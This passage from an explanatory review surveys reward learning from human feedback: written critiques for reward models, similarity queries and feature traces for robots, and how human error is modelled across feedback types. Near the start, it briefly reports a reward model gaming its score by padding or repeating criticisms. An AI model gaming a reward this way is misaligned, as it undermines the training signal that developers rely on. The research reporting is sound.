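where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the bonus. When every attempt at a pair picks the right answer, labels alone give them all the same reward and the model learns nothing from that pair. The bonus lets training distinguish the good critiques from the lucky ones.

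The details matter because the model exploits weaknesses in the score. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the model wrote too many criticisms so that some would match. With F1, it learned to repeat the same criticism during long training runs, so they told gpt-5-mini to give repetitive critiques a zero. Giving the bonus to attempts with the wrong pick also made the results worse.

Most preference datasets contain labels but no written critiques. Wang and colleagues had critiques for 36,255 of their 164,062 pairs, about 22%. Giving the bonus only to those pairs was worse than never giving it, apparently because the model was then rewarded for different things on the two parts of the data. They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the first model's critique, without a human critique. Its prediction supplies the bonus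 for the other 78%.

MetaRM becomes less accurate as the reward model's critiques change, so each training step first updates MetaRM on new critiques of the pairs that also have human critiques. In a smaller experiment, half the pairs had human critiques. Giving the other half no bonus led to an average accuracy of 53.5% for one model and 61.7% for another, and using the updated MetaRM raised these to 55.5% and 63.6%.

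In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RM-NLHF averaged 63.4% on seven tests, compared with 61.6% for the same training on labels alone. (The paper's own average of 64.8% for RM-NLHF leaves out one of the seven tests.) Conventional reward models of about the same size, which give a score without reasons, averaged 66% to 69%. The approach looked better with 32 billion parameters, where RM-NLHF averaged 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a conventional model with 70 billion.

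The small difference in accuracy led to a larger difference when Wang and colleagues used the two 7-billion-parameter reward models to train chatbots. Four AI judges compared the chatbots' answers. The chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of the comparisons and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. RM-NLHF's critiques were also less formulaic than those of the reward model trained on labels. They contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633, and used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

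### From a similarity score to a checklist

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a yes or no. EnGRICH, the method by Li and colleagues, turns it into a checklist instead. A strong language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first converts 12,000 human critiques into lists of specific claims, such as "Response B's multiplication is wrong". A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to write such a list from the prompt and the two answers alone. A verifier then checks the reward model's critique against the list and marks each claim as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e claims in each group, the score is

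q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With two matches, one missing claim and one incorrect one, q = 4/7, or 0.57. If the critique had left out the incorrect claim, q would be 0.67. A correct pick earns 1 plus a bonus of λq, which depends on the quality of the critique, and a wrong pick earns nothing.

The checklist also helps when all eight attempts at a pair are wrong, in which case the model would otherwise learn nothing. EnGRICH chooses one attempt, shows the model which claims it missed or got wrong, and asks for a revision without revealing the right answer. If the model then picks correctly, the revision replaces the original attempt, and the model trains on it as if it had been written without help. However, the model could succeed just by switching its pick, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision isn't proof of better evidence.

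The rubric generator learns throughout. For pairs with a human critique, its lists should rank the model's attempts in the same order as the human-derived list does. For the other 48,000 pairs, its lists only have to score attempts with the right pick above attempts with the wrong one.

Li and colleagues compared the main methods on the same 60,000 pairs, except that imitation used only the pairs with human critiques. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests.

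| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, RM-NLHF performed about as well as training on labels. This suggests that its benefit is small or depends on the set-up, but it doesn't refute the original result, because Li and colleagues used other base models, less data and their own version of the method. EnGRICH scored about 3 points higher than training on labels with both models. With EnGRICH, 17.1% of Gemma's correct picks had flawed critiques, compared with 25.8% for a version without the bonus.

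It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the human critiques. When Li and colleagues stopped training the rubric generator after its initial training on human feedback, Gemma's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the result for labels alone. The later training used critiques for a fifth of the pairs and only labels for the rest. But results improved steadily as they increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000.

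### Are critiques worth the extra work?

That last experiment kept all 60,000 labels and added critiques, so it doesn't show whether critiques are a better use of annotators' time than more labels. If writing one critique took as long as giving four labels, annotators could have given 48,000 more labels in the time they spent on 12,000 critiques. A fair test would compare the 60,000 labels plus critiques with 108,000 labels alone, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran one. Highlighting took CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators little extra time, but writing sentences presumably takes longer. WildReward avoids this extra time because its users were writing anyway, but most of them gave no feedback.

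Some written feedback is also too vague to help much. "Be more careful" fits almost any route a robot could take. In RM-NLHF, if an annotator mainly argues that one answer is "more detailed", the model can earn the bonus with equally vague praise of the same answer. EnGRICH's rubric generator is meant to produce claims that can be checked against the answers, but a stronger model had to derive the original examples from whatever the annotators wrote.

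The reward can also reflect the judgments of the model that interprets the comments. Wang and colleagues tested three models on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. When judging whether a critique matched the human one, gpt-4o-mini was right 73% of the time, gpt-5-mini 86% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%. With so few examples, gpt-5-mini's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. In WildReward, the interpreting model, gpt-oss-120b, overruled users when it judged a refusal to be justified. That may well have been the right decision, but the resulting reward reflects the model's judgment as well as the users' wishes.

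### Similar or sound?

Rewarding a model for similarity to a human critique assumes that the critique is right and reasonably complete. Finding a serious error that the annotator overlooked lowers the model's precision score, while repeating an annotator's mistake raises its score. Annotators may also give plausible reasons that had little to do with their choice, as in Wu's experiment with swapped answers.

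Even so, the human critique is useful as a reference. When Wang and colleagues asked gpt-5-mini to judge the 49 critiques without a human critique, it was right only 49% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, so stronger models may need less help. Wang and colleagues suggest that human critiques might turn out to be unnecessary.

Li and colleagues state that their score measures quality only relative to the checklist and the verifier's marks. Their two direct measures of critique quality have the same limitation, since both compare the model's critique with a human one. On one of them, which counts matching points on a scale from 0 to 100, EnGRICH scored only 18.2 with Qwen and 19.4 with Gemma. Its critiques therefore still differed considerably from the human ones, though people's critiques might also differ considerably from one another.

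Using the critiques to revise answers is a more independent test. Wang and colleagues compared a reward model trained with RM-NLHF to one trained on labels alone. Each model critiqued pairs of answers to programming problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the critiques to write a final answer under the strict editing rules. The programs passed every test on 87.2% of the 164 problems with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the other model's, a difference of eight problems. On 500 maths problems, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. In a similar test, EnGRICH's critiques led to larger gains than RM-NLHF's, but each reward model also chose which answers to revise, so better selection may explain part of the difference.

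## Similarity queries and feature traces: feedback about representation

A complaint such as "you came too close to my laptop" can only improve a robot's reward model if the model's input contains information about that distance. This input is a *representation*, a list of numbers that describes the robot's behaviour. An engineer may choose what the numbers measure, such as speed and height above the table, or a neural network may calculate them from camera images. Similarity queries and feature traces help improve the representation, but people still have to show in some other way which behaviour they prefer.

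### Why more comparisons may not help

Let φ(τ) be the representation of a trajectory τ, so that the trajectory's reward is R(φ(τ)). Suppose the household robot carries coffee across a desk, and φ records only the mug's height and speed. One route passes over the owner's laptop, and another goes around it at the same height and speed. Both routes have the same φ, so they get the same reward, and the Bradley–Terry model gives each a 50% chance of winning a comparison, no matter how often the owner picks the second route.

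In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out that the choice of features limits the reward whatever form R takes. A larger network can combine the feature values in more complicated ways, but it can't recover information they don't contain, such as what happened to the food in the feeding task. Extra comparisons can even do harm. If the routes around the laptop are usually slower, the model may learn to reward slowness.

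The alternative is to give the network raw joint positions or images and have it learn the features from people's comparisons. The raw input contains the information, but the network has to learn which features matter and how to weigh them at the same time, and many combinations of features and weights fit the same answers. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that nobody can realistically specify every relevant feature in advance, and that learning a representation from raw data takes many highly varied examples.

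Learning which features of a task matter is a separate problem from learning what a person prefers. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that brings its owner coffee. On some days the owner wants a favourite mug carried close to the table in case the robot drops it. On others, steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, so the owner wants the mug carried well clear of the table. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but an espresso can pass close by. The preferences change, but height and distance from the laptop matter every time. A robot that already has those two features only needs to learn what the owner currently wants.

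### Asking which behaviours are alike

In Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL), a person sees three trajectories and picks the two most alike, without having to name any features. This is easier than judging whether two trajectories are similar, which would require each person to set a threshold for "similar". The idea is that two behaviours will seem alike if they agree on everything that matters, even when the movements look different.

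The answers train an *embedding*, a network that turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, so that similar trajectories end up close together. Suppose the person says that A and B are alike and C is the odd one out. If d is the squared distance between two trajectories' lists and A is the reference point (the anchor), the *triplet loss* is

L = max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0)

The margin α sets how much further away C should be than B. With α = 1 and distances of 0.5 to B and 1.5 to C, the loss is 0, so training doesn't change these distances. If the distances were swapped, the loss would be 2, and training would pull B closer and push C away. The margin also rules out a useless solution in which every trajectory gets the same numbers, because all the distances would then be 0 and the loss would be 1 for every question.

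SIRL's questions have no fixed anchor, so its loss counts each answer twice, once with A as the anchor and once with B. If C is 1.5 from A but only 1.2 from B, the second calculation adds 0.3 to the loss.

Other methods name the anchor and treat the answer as a noisy choice:

P(B is more like A than C is) = exp(−d(A, B)) / (exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C))) = σ(d(A, C) − d(A, B))

At distances of 0.5 and 1.5, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with closeness in place of return. Unlike the triplet loss, it never stops pushing B and C apart, though the push weakens as the gap grows.

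Both formulas depend only on distances and contain no reward. A mirror image of the embedding would therefore fit the answers equally well, so the answers don't show which direction is better.

### Adding the reward

To learn the reward R, SIRL freezes the embedding φ and fits R to ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose, for simplicity, that φ consists of the mug's height and its distance from the laptop, and that R is a weighted sum of the two. Two clips differ only in height, at 0.2 and 0.8. An owner worried about the favourite mug might have a weight of −2 on height, which gives the lower clip a probability of σ(1.2) = 0.77 of being preferred. On the day of the hot meal, the weight might be 2 and the probability 0.23. Only R has to change between the two cases. In SIRL itself, R is a small neural network, and the numbers in φ need not correspond to named features.

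### SIRL in simulation and with people

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people. In a small grid world, 19 numbers described each trajectory, and the four relevant features were the distances to three objects and the angle of the robot's cup. In the harder task, 2,037 numbers described each trajectory of a robot arm over a table. The four relevant features were the arm's height, whether it held objects upright, and its distances from a laptop and a person. A program answered each similarity query by picking the two trajectories whose relevant feature values were closest.

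They compared SIRL with four other ways of getting a representation:

- a network that learned to compress and reconstruct trajectories, with no human input
- a network trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards
- a network trained on the preferences of one person who weighed all the features equally
- an untrained network with random parameters

SIRL and the preference-trained networks were trained on equal numbers of answers, ranging from 100 to 1,000. The researchers measured how well a linear formula could recover the four true features from each representation. They also used each representation to learn 20 new rewards, with up to 190 comparisons per reward, and tested the learned rewards on new pairs.

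With enough answers, SIRL did best on both measures in both tasks. With only 100 answers in the arm task, SIRL without pre-training did no better than the untrained network. Surprisingly, the untrained network often beat the networks trained on preferences. Those networks may have learned features that merely correlated with the first set of rewards. The simulation favours SIRL, though, because the program judged similarity by exactly the features that the rewards depended on.

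Ten people then took part in a simpler version of the arm task, in which only height and distance from the laptop mattered. Each answered 100 similarity queries, then 100 comparisons based on an assigned scenario, such as one where smoke in the kitchen meant the robot should stay high above the table. The embedding trained on everyone's similarity answers was twice as predictive of the true features as an untrained network. It also led to significantly more accurate rewards, but the effect was much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues didn't test the preference-trained networks with real people. They had told the participants which two features mattered, and they acknowledge that this almost "engineered" the representation they were trying to discover.

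### Triplets from camera images

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, applied triplets to video. Their method, RAPL, takes a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusts its last layer so that the network represents each frame of a robot's video as 32 numbers. RAPL then measures the distance between two videos using optimal transport, which matches their frames so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible.

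RAPL's triplets, unlike SIRL's, are based on preferences. A simulated person ranks three videos from best to worst, and the program assumes that the second is more like the best one than the third is. RAPL's results therefore support training on triplets more than they support asking people about similarity. RAPL also rewards the robot for behaviour that lies close to an expert's video in the new representation, instead of fitting a reward to further comparisons.

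In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. When trained using RAPL with 150 rankings, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as when trained on the true reward. With 25 rankings, it still succeeded about 45% of the time. Ordinary preference learning with 150 rankings reached no more than about 10%, and doubling the data helped only slightly. Maps of what influenced each network showed that RAPL's depended mainly on the objects and the goal, while the ordinary one also responded to the background and the arm itself.

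RAPL used ten expert videos that the ordinary method didn't, but the videos alone can't explain the difference. Several other representations used them in the same way and also got no higher than about 10%.

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), Tian, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with real robots and people. A robot had to pick up a cup by its handle, place a fork gently in a bowl without touching the tines, and lift a bag of crisps by its edges. For each task, a person ranked 20 sets of videos. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings, then used it to label 200 more rankings for training the policy. The table gives the share of 15 trials in which the person approved of the robot's behaviour.

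| Task | Before training | Ordinary method, 20 rankings | Ordinary method, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Crisps | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A gap of 0.1 amounts to only one or two trials, so RAPL's lead over the ordinary method with 60 rankings is convincing only in the crisps task. Its lead with equal data is larger and appears in all three tasks. Needing fewer rankings matters because collecting 200 for one task took about a day.

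Triplets did much worse in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024). The researchers wanted a reward that would transfer between simulated robots of different shapes, and they trained on videos of both good and bad performance. On a shape missing from the training data, the triplet reward ranked 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 85% for a reward fitted directly to comparisons. Policies trained on the triplet reward also did badly, even though that reward had used far more labels.

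Mattson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, the mixed quality of the videos and their use of simple distances instead of optimal transport, but they didn't test either. Their triplets, like RAPL's, came from a program's rankings. Such rankings have a separate weakness, since two bad videos may be bad in different ways, and the better one may look nothing like the good video.

### Feature traces

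A person who knows which feature is missing can teach it directly with feature traces, movements along which that feature steadily rises or falls. To teach "closeness to the laptop", the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and guides it away until the distance seems safe, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, introduced feature traces because people are unreliable at giving exact feature values but can easily produce an ordered sequence. Each state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 31 states provides 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. A neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, with feature values in place of returns.

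This orders the states within each trace but doesn't connect one trace to another, so the method also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. It trains the network to give a probability of 0.5 when comparing two starts or two ends. Ten traces provide 90 of these extra pairs. The person can indicate when a trace begins only partway up the scale.

The robot can also detect that it needs a new feature. If the owner pushes its arm away from the laptop, the robot computes the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on its existing features. If the actual push was much less efficient, the owner was probably trying to change something else. The robot represents this with a low rationality coefficient β, which here measures how well the existing features explain the push. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for traces, uses them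 to learn the new feature, closeness to the laptop, and adds it to the reward with a weight of zero. It then uses the original push to update the weight, learning that the owner wants the arm farther from the laptop.

On a real robot arm, experts could teach simple features, such as distance from a table or laptop, with four traces, but a feature that involved passing between two objects needed more. When one feature was missing, the rewards learned this way were closer to the true reward than those a neural network learned from demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Causal confusion is still a danger with traces. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train on the arm's positions and orientations together because the two were correlated, so they used one or the other.

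Twelve people without experience of the method then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much better than untrained ones, and good enough to improve a reward that lacked just one feature. But when Bobu and colleagues built whole rewards from these features, the rewards did not reliably beat those learned from demonstrations. The comparison favored the demonstrations, which came from experts using the real robot, but the result still suggests that errors in several features add up.

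The participants were teaching features the researchers had described to them. Someone who wants the robot to make them feel comfortable may not know how to guide its arm from more comfort to less. A rule that either applies or doesn't, such as never entering a certain area, is also awkward to teach with a gradual movement. Similarity queries work better when people can't name or demonstrate what matters, but they require hundreds of answers, while a feature taught with traces may need ten or fewer.

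### One representation for many users

Collecting hundreds of similarity answers may be reasonable if later users don't have to repeat the work. In SIRL's user study, Bobu and colleagues also trained the embedding on nine people's similarity answers and used it to learn the tenth person's preferences. The learned rewards were almost as accurate as when the tenth person's similarity answers were included. A set of 1,000 answers works out to 100 per user if ten people use the embedding and one per user if 1,000 do, though every user still has to supply their own comparisons.

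A representation can also transfer between robots. When Tian and colleagues trained RAPL on videos of one robot arm and used it to score another, the correlation between its rewards and the true ones fell from 0.59 to 0.47. The correlation for ordinary preference learning was lower, and fell from 0.38 to 0.31.

Researchers have collected similarity answers on a much larger scale for photographs. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) uses 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who picked the odd one out of three objects. The 1,854 objects form about a billion possible sets of three, so even this collection covers less than half a percent of them, and an embedding has to predict the answers for the rest.

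### Alike in what way?

Sharing answers works best when people agree about what makes two behaviours similar. Suppose clip A shows the robot carrying the mug low and well clear of the laptop. Clip B is also low but passes over the laptop, and clip C is clear of the laptop but high. If each difference counts as 1, B and C are equally distant from A, and a person asked which is more like A is equally likely to choose either. Someone who counts the laptop difference double chooses C with probability 0.73, and someone who counts the height difference double chooses B with the same probability.

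Some participants in SIRL's study struggled to weigh the two features against each other. Their answers may also have depended on what they wanted at the time, since an owner who has just spilled coffee on a laptop will probably notice laptops first. If so, similarity queries partly reveal how much each feature matters, as well as which features matter. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* handles uncertain answers by estimating a probability for each of the three options and training on those probabilities instead of a single choice.

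People can also judge similarity by something irrelevant to the task. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) used similarity answers to choose example images to help people classify new ones. With these examples, laypeople diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with examples from a network trained only on the correct diagnoses. But annotators sometimes said that an image was more like one from the wrong category. In a simulation with two fictional insect species, a program judged similarity only by tail length and texture, which were the same in both species. The program identified the species correctly 57% of the time when its examples came from a network trained only on its similarity answers, compared with 100% when it weighed all features equally. Their method therefore trains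 the network on both correct labels and similarity answers.

A frozen embedding makes such mistakes hard to undo. Training pulls together the behaviours that people call alike, so a difference they overlooked may disappear from the representation, and later comparisons can't bring it back. Similarity queries also don't solve the problem of features that always occur together, like size and colour in the box example.

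Chatbot answers can differ in even more ways. Suppose one answer is correct and blunt, another is correct and friendly, and a third is wrong and friendly. A person could reasonably pair the first two for their accuracy or the last two for their tone. If most people paired answers by tone, the embedding might place right and wrong answers so close together that a reward model built on it could hardly distinguish them. Asking "which two are equally accurate?" would avoid this, but the developer would have to know in advance that accuracy matters.

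## Human error and information compared across types

Some kinds of feedback are much easier to give than others. The household robot's owner can readily say which of two clips shows the cleaner floor, but might steer the robot into a table leg while demonstrating a route by remote control. The noisy-choice model can represent this difference with a lower rationality coefficient β for demonstrations than for comparisons. Many methods instead set β to 1 for every type or omit it, which has the same effect.

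### Estimating beta

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether it is worth estimating β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They give a person a known reward, such as points for landing on tiles of each colour, and ask them to give feedback as if they wanted those points. β is then the only unknown in the noisy-choice formula, so the learner picks the value that makes the person's answers most probable.

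For comparisons in which the better option is always worth 1 point more, the estimate for a person who picks it with frequency p is β = ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives a β of 1 for someone who is right 73% of the time and 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time.

The simulations used 10-by-10 grids with four tile colours, and the learner considered 1,000 possible reward functions. The learner estimated β from 20 calibration answers, then received five answers about an unknown reward. When the simulated person was unreliable, estimating β led to much lower regret than assuming β = 1, and almost the same regret as knowing the true β. When the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did little harm.

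### Why overestimating beta is worse

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the owner values one route 1 point more than another or 1 point less. Each answer multiplies the odds of the ordering it favors by e^β. One mistaken comparison therefore multiplies the odds of the wrong ordering by about 2.7 if the robot assumes β = 1, and by about 22,000 if it assumes β = 10.

If the owner's true β is 1, 27% of their answers will be wrong. If the robot asks five times, there is about a one in eight chance that most of the answers will be wrong. When three of the five are wrong, a robot that assumes β = 1 gives the wrong ordering a probability of 73%, and a few more answers could change that. A robot that assumes β = 10 gives the wrong ordering a probability of more than 99.99%.

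Underestimating β does less harm than overestimating it. An owner with a β of 10 almost never makes a mistake on these questions. After five correct answers, a robot that assumes β = 1 is 99.3% sure of the right ordering. It is less confident than it should be, but it makes the right choice. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate.

This advice comes with three short proofs, one of which is wrong as stated. Its conclusion is that if a person never errs, no other reward can fit their choices better than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes. Suppose the true gap between two options is 1 point and the learner assumes β = 1. The true reward then gives the correct choice a probability of 0.73, but a reward with a gap of 2 points gives it 0.88 and so fits better. Underestimating β can therefore distort the learned reward. In the simulations,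 it increased the error in the reward values, but the resulting behaviour was still about as good.

### Mistakes that beta cannot describe

People also make systematic mistakes, which a single noise parameter such as β may not capture. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglected the future, people who focused on the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. Estimating β from demonstrations lowered regret for the first two groups, but not for the third. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random, regret for people who both neglected the future and focused on intense moments was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with an estimated β, and 0.05 when the learner knew the exact biases.

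The β that best described an optimist varied considerably between reward functions, so a value estimated during calibration didn't apply to the real task. When the optimism or pessimism was extreme, every candidate reward fitted the person's behaviour about equally badly, so the learner couldn't identify the right one.

An owner who wrongly believes that the mop never drips might demonstrate a route across the carpet every time. Lowering β makes the robot trust these demonstrations less, but it can't reveal that the owner dislikes wet carpets. A comparison of video clips could, because the owner would see the wet carpet. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes lowering β for chatbot comparisons where bias is likely. This too reduces the weight of a biased answer without correcting it.

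### Which type tells the learner more

Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are equally reliable at demonstrations and comparisons, a demonstration, which is a choice among every possible trajectory, provides more information only if people are fairly reliable. If they are unreliable, a well-chosen comparison provides more.

A simplified version of an example in their appendix shows why. Suppose the owner cares about only one feature, the robot's speed or its height, and wants it either high or low. The four possibilities are equally likely, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. For each feature, the owner could demonstrate one very high version, one very low version, ten slightly high versions and ten slightly low ones. An extreme version is worth 3 if it goes in the direction the owner wants and −3 if it goes in the opposite direction. A slight version is worth 1 or −1. Versions that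 vary the other feature are worth 0. The robot can request a demonstration or ask the owner to compare a very fast clip with a very slow one.

| β | Information from a demonstration | Information from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 3 | 1.98 bits | 0.50 bits |

With β = 3, the owner demonstrates the extreme version they want 97% of the time, so a demonstration leaves little doubt about what they want. The comparison provides at most half a bit, because there is a 50% chance that the owner cares only about height. With β = 0.3, 89% of demonstrations are slight versions, which reveal very little. The comparison reveals more because it doesn't include slight versions as options. But the robot has to ask about the right feature, which becomes harder as the number of possible features grows.

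A learner that chooses its own questions therefore uses β twice, to pick the type of feedback and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed 1 for all three underrated comparisons, and correcting β when choosing questions was particularly important. In another simulation, the learner assumed 10 when the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and correcting β when interpreting the answers mattered more. A low guess for β is therefore less safe when the learner also has to choose between types of feedback.

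### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method with seven people, who used a similar grid. Demonstrations were deliberately difficult, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. When the method was tested on one reward, the learner estimated β from that person's feedback on the other four.

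Estimating β significantly improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). Estimating β made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), since people answered those almost perfectly.

These p-values may be too low, because the 35 trials came from only seven people. They gave all their demonstrations before any comparisons, so practice may have helped with the comparisons. Above all, the researchers built the difference in difficulty into the interface. The study shows that estimating β helps when one type of feedback is much harder to give, but it doesn't show how much harder demonstrations usually are.

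### Estimating beta without a known reward

Calibration is practical in a game with points, but it would be hard to get a chatbot annotator to temporarily adopt a known taste in poetry. The alternative is to estimate β and the reward together from ordinary answers, but those don't separate β from the scale of the rewards. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) avoids this problem by modeling rationality as the sum of a known function and an adjustable one. The known function fixes the scale, so the data can determine both the adjustable function and the reward, which the method assumes is a weighted sum of known features.

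Another common approach, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), is to give each annotator their own β. Relative reliability is easier to estimate than absolute reliability. If two annotators compare the same pair of answers many times, and one picks the better answer 73% of the time and the other 88%, the second has twice the β of the first, whatever the scale of the rewards. This assumes that both have the same preferences; otherwise, a careful annotator with unusual preferences will look careless.

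### The same noise in six types

These experiments use tiny grids. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, compares six types of simulated feedback in ten larger environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks.

| Type | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Scored a segment from 1 to 10 according to its return |
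| Comparison | Chose the segment with the higher return |
| Demonstration | Recorded a trained expert policy, and treated the result as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | Had the expert start from the same point as a segment, and kept the result if it was better |
| Description | Gave the average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Chose the cluster with the higher average reward |

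Each dataset contained 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters. The researchers trained a reward model on each type of feedback, then trained a policy on each reward model. With error-free feedback, some types matched the expert in three environments. The two descriptive types generally did best, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. In that task and in one with a four-legged "ant", policies trained on the learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

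To simulate mistakes, the program added noise to the underlying rewards and derived the answers from the altered values. The noise came from a Gaussian distribution cut off at the ends of the scale. In the paper, β is the amount of noise, so a higher β means less reliable feedback, the reverse of its usual meaning. A comparison changed only if the noise reversed the order of the two returns, which mostly happened when they were close. For demonstrations, the program altered the recorded states and actions without replaying them, so the result might not be a movement the robot could make.

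More noise generally made the learned rewards less accurate, but the policies often still performed surprisingly well. Descriptions were the most robust, with a large drop in performance only in the swimming task. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward, while the correlation for demonstrations was already low and changed less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially for corrections. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar segments. In contrast, all four of Tien and colleagues' imperfect users made policies worse.

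Each description gives the reward model a number for a single step, so the model doesn't have to infer which of 50 steps led to a rating. Real feedback would probably lack this advantage, because a person would have to score thousands of averaged robot postures, some of which no robot ever took. The researchers acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult.

The researchers also assumed Gaussian noise rather than measuring human error, and they say it may underestimate mistakes such as misclicks and misunderstandings. They gave every type of feedback a comparable amount of noise, so the experiment shows how well each type tolerates a given amount of error, but not which type people get wrong most often.

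### Accurate rewards and good policies

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues found only a weak link between how closely a learned reward correlated with the true reward and how well the resulting policy performed. In the ant task, the correlation was high but the policy performed worse than the expert. In a simulated humanoid task, the policy performed nearly as well as the expert although the correlation was low, particularly for demonstrations.

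A reward model must rank good behaviour above the alternatives a policy can reach, but its exact values matter less. A reward model trained on demonstrations learns to distinguish an expert from random movement, which may be enough to teach a humanoid to walk. However, a reward model can be accurate on recorded behaviour and wrong about new behaviour that a policy discovers, as happened with the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' work.

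Comparisons worked relatively well with small datasets, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably worse. However, the program set the rating scale and the clusters using the full dataset before discarding most of the answers, which may have affected those two types in particular.

### Combining types

If different types of feedback fail in different ways, combining them should help. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues tried this by training a reward model on each type, putting the outputs on a common scale and averaging them. They also tried giving more weight to the models that were more certain:

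r̂ = Σ (r̂ᵢ / σᵢ) / Σ (1 / σᵢ)

Here r̂ᵢ is the reward predicted from type i, and σᵢ is the amount of disagreement among several versions of that model.

Combining feedback types gave mixed results. In one running task, the combination did as well as the best single type. In a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Preliminary experiments in the running task suggest that one bad model can make the combination perform worse. Corrections were the worst single type in that task, and every pair of types that excluded them did better than either type alone. But the researchers could identify the worst type because they knew the true reward, which a developer wouldn't know.

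Averaging also has a problem that better weights may not fix: a reward model trained only on stops predicts a number for every situation, although a stop provides no information about most of them. The joint method of Baur and colleagues avoids this by fitting a single reward to all the answers. For ratings, it divides the range of returns with a series of thresholds, which need not be evenly spaced. A rating of 7 then means that the return probably fell between two particular thresholds, so ratings and comparisons don't need a common scale.

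### What an error-free answer rules out

Feedback types can also be compared by how many possible reward functions each answer eliminates, as in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, July 2026). The paper assumes that the teacher never errs and that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so each answer becomes one or more inequalities that the weights must satisfy. A set of answers is more informative when a smaller share of the possible weights satisfies every inequality.

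A comparison, correction or stop provides one inequality. A demonstration provides many, because every action in it must be at least as good as the alternatives. A ten-step demonstration with four possible actions at each step gives 30 inequalities, although some will be redundant.

In a small grid with two features, five randomly chosen demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. The order was the same for every number of queries tested, from 1 to 20, but comparisons had nearly caught up with demonstrations by 15. The paper's measurements don't show comparisons overtaking demonstrations within 20 queries, although one passage says this happens as the number of queries grows.

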